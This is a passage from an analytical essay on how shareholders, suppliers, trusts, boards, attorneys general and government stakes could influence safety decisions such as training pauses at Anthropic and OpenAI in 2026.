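SpaceX's restrictions may not last. Lawyers told Law360 (*SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*) that shareholders would certainly challenge the restrictions in court, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations if it cannot handle claims together.

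Shareholders could also sue over a safety delay that cost them money. Anthropic has some protection against this because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so its directors could defend a delay as part of their duty. But the law leaves the balancing to the directors, which would also help them defend a quick release.

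### Selling

Anthropic's shares fell back to nearly $83 on their second day of trading and then closed at $88.91. Zinner points out that these were trades between investors and did not change how much money Anthropic had raised.

If Anthropic's shares lost 13%, as Alphabet's did in a day in October, the company would have to sell about 15% more of them to raise the same sum the next time it needed money. Existing holders would then own a smaller part of the company. The founders would lose financially too, but their special share would still carry 50.1% of the vote because new shares cannot dilute it.

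Threatening to sell shares therefore works best when many investors do it and the company will soon need cash. It would have worked badly against Anthropic in late 2026, when the company had just raised more than it had to pay its suppliers in the next year.

### Suppliers that invest and lend

The companies that sell Anthropic its chips and computing have more specific rights than its shareholders. Some are also investors. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the investment arm of the chip maker TSMC. The shares have no general vote, but some buyers have separate contracts that set out when they must provide money.

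Google had agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. These arrangements resemble NASA's payments to SpaceX for reaching milestones, and they keep F high in the leverage formula.

The November sale cut the money still subject to conditions from $25 billion to $12.5 billion. Google paid about $10 billion and AMD $2.5 billion at once, and Anthropic counted both payments against what the two companies had promised. Anthropic could spend this money without meeting any further conditions, and Google and AMD could no longer withhold it.

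AMD's milestones concern the delivery and use of its chips, so if Anthropic slowed down its data centres during a safety review, it would receive AMD's remaining money later. These terms mildly discourage a pause. A supplier could write safety into its milestones, as NASA did when it paid SpaceX for extra tests. But a chip maker earns more when its customers use more chips, so it would lose business by punishing a customer for moving too fast.

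Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance part of the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Its contracts govern what happens if Anthropic does not pay the rent. Ordinary shareholders have no similar right, because they are not owed a payment on a fixed date. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

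Lenders can attach detailed conditions to a loan. Borrowers commonly agree to limit their other debts or keep a minimum amount of cash, and a lender can demand early repayment if they break the agreement. A lender could also ask for an outside safety inspection every year. It has a financial reason to care about safety, because it earns only interest if a risky release succeeds but may lose the whole loan if the company collapses. Shareholders keep the profits from a success, so they have more reason to take the risk.

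Part of Amazon's investment in Anthropic consisted of notes, a form of loan, which converted into Class N shares when Anthropic went public. Amazon thus exchanged a lender's claim to repayment for a stake with no general vote, though it remains one of Anthropic's most important suppliers.

Anthropic's suppliers also depend on Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on computing from Google, $110.0 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft. A supplier that cut Anthropic off over a safety dispute would put a very large contract at risk, so this is unlikely. Anthropic could also move some of its work to the other suppliers, though probably not quickly.

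### The bills during a pause

Anthropic's commitments for computing and other purchases and leases came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Spread evenly, this is about $8.2 billion every six weeks, which is the shortest delay that Anthropic announced in November for training its next model.

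Anthropic must keep paying for much of its computing capacity during a pause because it reserved that capacity in advance. Once Google, Amazon and Microsoft have delivered the capacity, Anthropic owes them payment even if the machines are off, so a pause saves very little. A cloud company spends billions on a data centre before the customer runs anything there, and the guaranteed payment protects it if the customer changes its mind.

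Anthropic's own customers have promised much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many can cut their usage or leave at short notice. A pause that let competitors get ahead could therefore reduce Anthropic's income while its bills stayed the same. The company told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Anthropic therefore has a reason to hurry even if no supplier asks it to.

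Still, Anthropic can afford a six-week pause in training. The $8.2 billion in commitments that fall due is about 7% of the $117 billion it raised, which would cover commitments at that rate for about 20 months even if it earned nothing. It could also keep selling its existing models during the pause. Its revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.24 billion over the first nine months, so third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. Six weeks at that rate would bring in $7.8 billion, nearly as much as the commitments.

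The $8.2 billion also overstates what a pause would waste. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, so about 80% went to research. If the commitments divide the same way, a six-week pause that idled every research computer would waste about $6.5 billion. A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would waste less, since researchers could use the machines for smaller experiments or safety tests. Losing customers to a competitor would add a cost that is much harder to estimate.

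Pauses will become more expensive. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to arise by the end of 2030. After the first $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027, or $13.5 billion for every six weeks. That is as much each year as the entire 2026 share sale raised, and only much higher revenue can cover it. A safety delay that Anthropic could fund from its savings in 2026 might later require new loans or shares, whose providers could object to the delay.

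Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic had to order capacity years before it knew what revenue the capacity would bring, and that it planned around a pessimistic forecast, near the bottom tenth of possible outcomes. If it keeps to that policy, it should usually have some money to spare for a pause. Its commitments are so large that it is hard for outsiders to tell how cautious the forecast is.

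### Do liability and reputation make investors cautious?

There is a reasonable case that markets can discipline developers. A serious accident would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and probably lead to new laws, all of which would cost shareholders money. Business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, are particularly likely to leave a supplier they consider reckless. Investors would foresee these losses and prefer careful managers. Hausman's study of nuclear plants, whose new owners lost money whenever a reactor shut down, shows that a profit motive can at least coexist with good maintenance.

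The argument is weaker for harm to people outside the company, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $2 billion by skipping six weeks of tests, but skipping them adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $500 billion. The expected harm is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so the tests are worth doing. But the shareholders' expected loss is at most 1% of the company's $100 billion value, or $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gained by skipping the tests.

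If the company in this example were worth $1 trillion, it could pay the whole $500 billion, so its shareholders' expected loss would rise to $5 billion and they would want the tests. Anthropic was worth more than that at its offering price, so liability should restrain it more than it would restrain a start-up. But this assumes that courts make the company pay. If the victims could prove their case only one time in five, the expected loss would fall back to $1 billion. Liability also does nothing to deter an accident so large that no company could pay for it.

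A pension fund that owns small stakes in thousands of companies would lose money if an AI accident damaged the whole economy, even if its AI shares did well, so it has more reason than a founder to want the tests. But large funds have few votes at these AI companies, and most outside votes at Alphabet still went against the AI proposals.

Investors will also buy shares that carry little power. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies since 1980, those with several classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that investors have not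 lost money by accepting founder control, and so have little reason to refuse it. They do not prove that founder control improves a business, because founders with the most promising companies may be able to demand the most votes.

Investors have the most leverage just before a company goes public, when they can still refuse to buy its shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the overseers of several large funds wrote to SpaceX at that stage, in May 2026, to object to Musk's control and the arbitration rules. They called the arrangement an "insulation of accountability" that no other large American company had. SpaceX kept the arbitration rules and in June raised about $75 billion from other buyers.

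## Boards and trusts meant to speak for the public

Outside shareholders cannot replace the people who run the largest AI companies, and many of those shareholders would lose money if a company delayed its work for safety reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given another body the power to choose directors, in the hope that it will protect the public. Anthropic created a trust to do this, and OpenAI uses the charity its business grew out of. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, so their directors have legal duties that go beyond profit.

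### What the law requires of directors

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The law does not rank these interests. Courts accept a decision if the directors were well informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve.

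Almost any reasoned decision passes this test, so the law mostly allows, rather than requires, directors to put the public first. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. In a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed that concern against the price.

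Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. Someone harmed by an AI model has no claim under this duty, though they may have one under other laws. In a company listed on a stock exchange, the shareholders who sue must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A small fund could afford that, but it would have to show that the directors' choice was close to irrational.

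Directors must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has served its stated benefit. Anthropic plans to report every year. In the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that the company had made significant progress but added, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." The company chose the five goals it measured itself against, and the trust contributed a closing commentary.

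### Who sits on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the serving trustees have chosen new ones by majority vote. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit, and the short terms let them reassess one another regularly. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped to draft the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

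Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security research group; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who had joined the trust in January, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

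Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, but one who hopes for a senior post there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Cuéllar may never have thought about that job while he was a trustee, but a waiting period between the two roles would remove the doubt.

None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). People who have run large institutions may be better than technical specialists at confronting a chief executive, but they would still need independent specialists to tell them when that was necessary.

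### The four board seats

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors but controls only three of those seats outright. The trust nominates a candidate for the fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can join or leave the board. Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control the committee. Daniela Amodei sits on it, which stock exchange rules would normally prevent, but Anthropic can use an exemption because the trust controls its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

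If the trust came into conflict with the founders, it could replace three of the seven directors. Gadinis told Ortutay that dismissing directors would take the trustees some effort and might still not give them a majority.

Vacancies have weakened the trust further. It gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026 and appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April. Then Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, found his seat still empty on 7 October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. For most of the year the trust was entitled to a majority of the board but did not have one, and it could have avoided this by filling the seat.

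### Who approves a risky release

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's share filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

Before each release, a team inside Anthropic examines how the model could help someone attack computer systems. Anthropic may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee them. In October, its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, who both hold seats that the trust fills.

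The trustees get a direct say in one situation. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds relatively little to the dangers other companies already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. A company in a race is most likely to use this excuse. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer prepare the case, and they could avoid the requirement by stressing other arguments.

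The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse a request in order to protect customers' secrets, or if the effort would be far out of proportion to the benefit. It must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

### The price of enforcing the trust

If the trustees neglected their task, someone would have to take them to court. The trustees themselves, the company and the founders' holding company can each enforce the trust agreement. Outside shareholders can do so only if they hold at least 10% of what the agreement calls "Non-Trust Voting Shares", have held that much continuously for a year, and keep it until the lawsuit ends. The 10% calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own.

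Anthropic has about 17 billion shares. Amazon and Google hold 28% of them in a class without a general vote, so at most about 12.2 billion shares carry one. Ten percent of those is 1.22 billion shares, which would cost about $102 billion at the offering price of $83. The cost is probably somewhat lower, because other suppliers also hold non-voting shares. But roughly $100 billion is far more than any ordinary investor could afford, and buying that many shares would push up the price.

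Twenty pension funds with $5 billion each could qualify together. Funds that first bought in November 2026 would have to wait a year, and all twenty would have to keep their shares throughout a case that might lower the share price. Amazon and Google own enough of the company but cannot qualify with the shares they hold now.

The high threshold protects the trustees from investors who might sue whenever a safety decision costs money. It also makes the trustees and the people they are meant to restrain the parties most able to enforce the trust. No member of the public can enforce it as a beneficiary, because Anthropic designed the trust around a purpose instead of named beneficiaries.

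Outsiders could not read these rules until the share sale. Anthropic published the trust agreement in October 2026 as part of its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier blog post, had complained that the company had not published the details and that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust.

Shareholders and founders can also end the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that this takes the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Mowshowitz read the filing the same way.

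The rule makes outside investors less of a threat to the trust because any one founder can block them. The larger risk is that all seven founders agree to remove the trust, perhaps because the trustees have opposed them on something important.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. By 2023 it had a business arm with outside investors, but the non-profit's directors still controlled both and had no duty to make the investors money. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within five days he had his job back and most of the directors were leaving.

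No investor had a vote. The pressure came from three directions:

1. **Staff.** About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. OpenAI without its researchers would have been worth very little.
2. **Microsoft.** The company had agreed that January to invest $10 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing. It offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him, so the employees could carry out their threat without much risk to themselves.
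3. **A pending share sale.** Investors led by the firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart.

The staff's threat was probably decisive, because carrying it out would have destroyed the organisation the directors were supposed to govern. In the leverage formula, F was nearly the whole company, R was close to zero, and Microsoft's offer raised p. The share sale helps explain why so many people signed, but many also admired Altman, and the directors never gave a convincing account of what he had done. The employees' letter accused the directors of telling managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

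Observers still disagree about whether the dismissal concerned safety. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think it apparently did, at least in part. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Whatever their reasons, the directors had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but their decision was reversed within a week.

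### The 2025 restructuring and the attorneys general

In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to change its structure, which limited the returns of investors and staff and gave the non-profit undisputed control. Critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, to intervene (Weiss, 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*). Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI was a Delaware charity based in California, so both could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, after talks with them, the company dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control.

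The two officials, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation. In return OpenAI gave several undertakings:

- The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore investors' interests.
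- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair stays off the company's board, and within a year at least one more of the foundation's directors would do the same.
- The company must tell Delaware's attorney general before it makes major changes to its governance.

Bonta also obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in California.

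OpenAI's foundation has much more formal power than Anthropic's trust, because it chooses every director of the company and its safety committee can halt a release. But Fried and Reiter found that the foundation had put all but one of its directors on the company's board. Bovens defines accountability as requiring one body to explain itself and another to question it. At OpenAI, nearly the same people do both, with the safety committee's chair as the main exception.

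The foundation also has a financial stake in OpenAI. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI put the foundation's holding at about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. A long safety delay that cut the company's value by 2% would have cost the foundation about $2.6 billion that it could otherwise have given to charity. Anthropic's trust has no such holding, so its trustees lose no money from a delay.

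The attorneys general are the most unusual part of the arrangement because they can act without owning shares and they answer to voters. Their power over OpenAI comes from its origins as a charity, so they have no such power over Anthropic, which started as a business. They also have many other duties and cannot review each new model, so they depend on the company's notices and on complaints from outsiders, much as Congress relies on outside complaints to oversee agencies.

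The attorneys general could also agree to weaker terms. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock exchange listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the plan. The attorneys general will probably face their hardest test when OpenAI resumes the plan.

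### Do mission boards drift towards investors?

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how the threat of a takeover could lead a company to abandon its good intentions. If a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, a bidder who plans to adopt it can offer shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will not settle the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for the harm and they sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and adopt the practice first. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift". Their remedies include unequal voting rights and boards that shareholders cannot replace.

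Anthropic and OpenAI used boards or trusts of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that both companies will drift toward profit anyway, because the designs weaken shareholders but do not restrain others who profit from growth. These "superstakeholders" are mainly employees paid in shares and the technology companies that provide money and computing. AI developers need both groups and cannot easily replace either. The chapter treats Sam Altman's return to OpenAI as evidence, since employees and Microsoft reversed the board's decision to fire him.

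The sums have grown much larger since then. NPR reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity and that each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. The other employees hold at most about $17 million each on average if the first figure includes the founders, and about $44 million if it does not. An employee might sincerely favour a delay and still hope the share price does not fall before they can sell.

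Fried and Reiter reply that such boards can also do too much, and compare them to the board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Several American states sold Unilever's securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the partner everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

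Fried and Reiter see the same result at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors, lost their seats, and saw prominent safety-minded researchers leave to start competing companies. They therefore prefer a design like Anthropic's, whose guardians can be removed, though they concede that this makes the trust more likely to do too little. When they wrote in May 2026, they understood that a large majority of investors could remove the trust. The terms NPR reported give the founders a veto, so the company's managers now hold much of that protection.

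Two failures are a small sample, and one of them was at an ice cream company. It is also uncertain whether the crisis made OpenAI less safe, since nobody can observe what the company would have become without it. But under both the drift argument and the reply to it, a board that acts against its chief executive needs support from the people who could leave. OpenAI's directors might have done better if they had prepared an explanation, chosen a successor whom the staff respected, and spoken to Microsoft beforehand. Anthropic's trust would face a similar problem if it tried to remove Dario Amodei, because any large rival would gladly hire the company's staff.

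### Anthropic's choices in 2026

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers continued. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. If the most careful developer stops, it will lose both its influence and the models on which it studies safety, and the others will set the pace. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, others will seize the opportunities those companies give up.

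This reasoning is weak because every developer can use it, and a promise that holds only when others make the same one gives nobody a reason to go first. The change also removed a standard for judging the company. Before February, outsiders could ask whether a given model had the promised safeguards. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh the risks case by case, and they need the trust's approval only if they rely on what competitors are doing.

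The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and released it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change. By the centre's count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signatories want AI to develop faster, so they did not all share one objection.

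In October, Mowshowitz had similarly concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did. When trading opened, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said.

Eleven days later, Anthropic did slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether or not it trains, so the delay had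 a cost. The announcement weakens the claim that Anthropic would never slow down without its rivals.

Critics can still call the delay small, since it lasts only weeks and smaller experiments continue. The delay's value depends on whether Anthropic uses the time to make the next model harder to steal or easier to control.

Amodei announced the delay himself, so it is better evidence of what the founders will accept than of what the trust could impose on them. The founders could change their minds and end it just as easily. Sharma recommends that a company state in advance who can order a pause, what evidence triggers one and who may override it. He also suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. At the coming year's rate, about $17 billion of Anthropic's commitments would fall due in that time. The trustees could use their right to information from the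 company to request that calculation now.

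## When the government or the public owns shares

Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's foundation are supposed to protect the public, but voters and elected officials do not choose them. If the government or a public fund owned shares in AI developers, people who answer to voters could help elect the directors. OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each backed some version of this idea in 2026. The public's influence over the companies would depend on the rights attached to the shares.

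The US government already owns shares in many companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, estimates that the Trump administration has taken stakes in 20 (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*).

### Ten percent of Intel

In August 2025 the chip maker Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, to the Commerce Department. In return the government released $8.9 billion it had already promised Intel, mostly as a grant under the CHIPS Act. Intel warned its investors that the government might become its largest shareholder.

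The government has much weaker rights than its stake suggests. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no right to information. The agreement, attached to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), requires the department to vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against any that it does not. The department can vote as it likes only if the proposal would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. It never has to vote in a way that breaks the law.

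If Intel's other shareholders proposed an outside safety inspection and the board opposed it, the government would have to vote against the inspection unless one of the exceptions applied. Intel told investors that the agreement would reduce their influence over directors and proposals.

The government also gave up conditions it could have enforced. Under the new agreement, most of the obligations Intel accepted in exchange for its CHIPS Act grant are treated as discharged, as far as the law allows. Once the government had paid the $5.7 billion due under that grant, it could no longer withhold that money, so F in the leverage formula was zero for it. The other $3.2 billion, for a secure military chip programme, still depends on the programme's terms.

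The deal does put pressure on Intel to keep its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. The government holds five-year warrants that let it buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel stops owning at least 51% of the foundry. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At that price, using the warrants would give the government a gain of more than $15 billion at the other shareholders' expense, so Intel has a strong reason to keep the foundry. A government could write similar warrants for an AI developer that become usable if the developer releases a model without an agreed outside test.

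### One share of US Steel

A golden share is a small or symbolic government holding that carries special rights, such as a veto over named decisions. The US government received one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for $14.2 billion. S&P Global (2025) reported that the government's single preferred share lets it appoint one independent director. The company also needs consent to change its name, move its headquarters or cut its planned investment. It cannot close or idle its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027, or its other plants before June 2035, except for temporary stoppages and disasters. Any action without the required consent is void, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*.

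The government has used this power. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, then reversed the decision. The White House said it had threatened to invoke the golden share, Transport Topics reported. That one share changed the company's plans, whereas the government's 433.3 million Intel shares would not let it vote freely on a safety proposal.

The government was able to obtain these rights because it could block the merger on national security grounds. Lawyers told S&P Global that the committee that reviews foreign investments often imposes similar conditions without taking a share. The same approach could work for AI when a developer needs the government's permission for, say, a large foreign investment. The government could ask for a veto over the release of models that had failed a specified test.

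US Steel's golden share also has a serious flaw. While Trump is president, the company needs his personal consent or that of someone he names, and federal agencies take over only after he leaves office. In November 2025 he chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the rights. A president with the same powers over an AI company could hold up a rival's model to help a political ally, or refuse to approve a model until the developer removed safety limits, as the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic do. A golden share meant for safety would need to name the agency that decides, the decisions the share covers and the evidence the agency must consider.

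China has gone further in using small stakes to gain board seats. State bodies have bought "special management shares", usually about 1%, in subsidiaries of technology companies. In 2021 a state-owned company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The social media company Weibo sold a similar stake with a board seat in 2020, and a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Officials have mainly wanted influence over what users can read and watch. It is hard to tell how much the shares add, because the Chinese government can give these companies orders without owning any. But a director sees a company's plans before it carries them out, and the US government has no right to see Intel's plans in advance.

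### The AI proposals of 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested government stakes in AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. At OpenAI's March valuation, its 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. The reported terms did not include votes or board seats.

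In June, Trump said a public stake "would be a beautiful thing", Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. People were discussing stakes of 1% to 5% at the time, but he did not settle on a size or a legal form. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. The choice matters for safety because a fund could vote all its shares together, but if the votes went to millions of separate accounts, the holders would find it very hard to act as a group.

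Sanders has gone much further and written a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would give a public fund half of every company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI, including sellers of data centres, chips and advanced robots. When Sanders met Altman in June, Altman agreed that the public should own some equity but rejected 50%.

| | OpenAI | Trump | Sanders |
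|---|---|---|---|
| Public's share | 5% of each leading developer | Not decided | 50% of each large AI company |
| How the public gets it | Companies contribute shares | Not decided | One-time tax, paid in shares |
| Who holds it | A public fund | A fund or individual accounts | A fund run by seven commissioners |
| Votes and board seats | None reported | Not decided | Half the votes in each share class, and as many directors as they can elect |
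| Safety decisions the public could force | None through the shares | None specified | Could block decisions that need a majority of shareholders, and perhaps of directors |
| Latest known position | Very preliminary talks in July 2026 | Early discussions in June 2026 | In a Senate committee |

OpenAI's plan would probably need an act of Congress, since no existing law clearly covers it. Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June with no cosponsors, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

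### What Sanders's half would control

Companies would pay the tax by issuing new shares. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to the Treasury, so existing holders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to match them with shares for the public. A company that paid too little would have to hand over enough shares to bring the public's stake up to 60%.

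The public would receive half of each class of share, so founders would lose their current control. For example, if Meta's AI business kept Meta's current share classes, Mark Zuckerberg's 60.8% of the votes would fall to 30.4%. The fund would have 50% and the other shareholders 19.6%, so the fund would win any vote in which even a few of those shareholders supported it.

At Anthropic the result is harder to predict. A literal reading of Sanders's bill would require Anthropic to issue the fund duplicates of the special shares held by the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The fund would then have half the general vote and share the trust's right to elect most of the board. The bill has no rule for cases where the fund and the trust back different candidates.

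Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model, so the fund's influence over safety would depend mainly on the directors it elected. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sen. Bernie Sanders promised the government equal representation on company boards. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes the commissioners using their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. But the bill guarantees neither half the board seats nor a veto. The commissioners would have to elect as many directors as their shares allowed, a number that would depend on each company's rules.

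If the fund did win half the seats, its directors could block a budget for a new training run or the appointment of a chief executive, and could demand safety tests in exchange for their votes. But they could not order a six-week delay unless at least one other director agreed. If the company let its managers release models without asking the board, a tied board could not stop them.

The bill would protect these directors better than the law on public benefit corporations does. Promoting public safety would count as a proper purpose even when it cost shareholders money, and nobody could sue the directors for it. But safety would be one of five goals, along with worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them, so commissioners who worried most about a company's solvency could support a quick release.

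Another clause would bar the commissioners from using their votes in competing companies to coordinate how those companies compete. This sensibly guards against a cartel, but it might also stop the commissioners from making OpenAI and Anthropic pause at the same time, which would be a very useful safety measure. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone because, it said, rivals would race ahead. A public owner of half of each company would be well placed to solve that problem if the bill allowed it.

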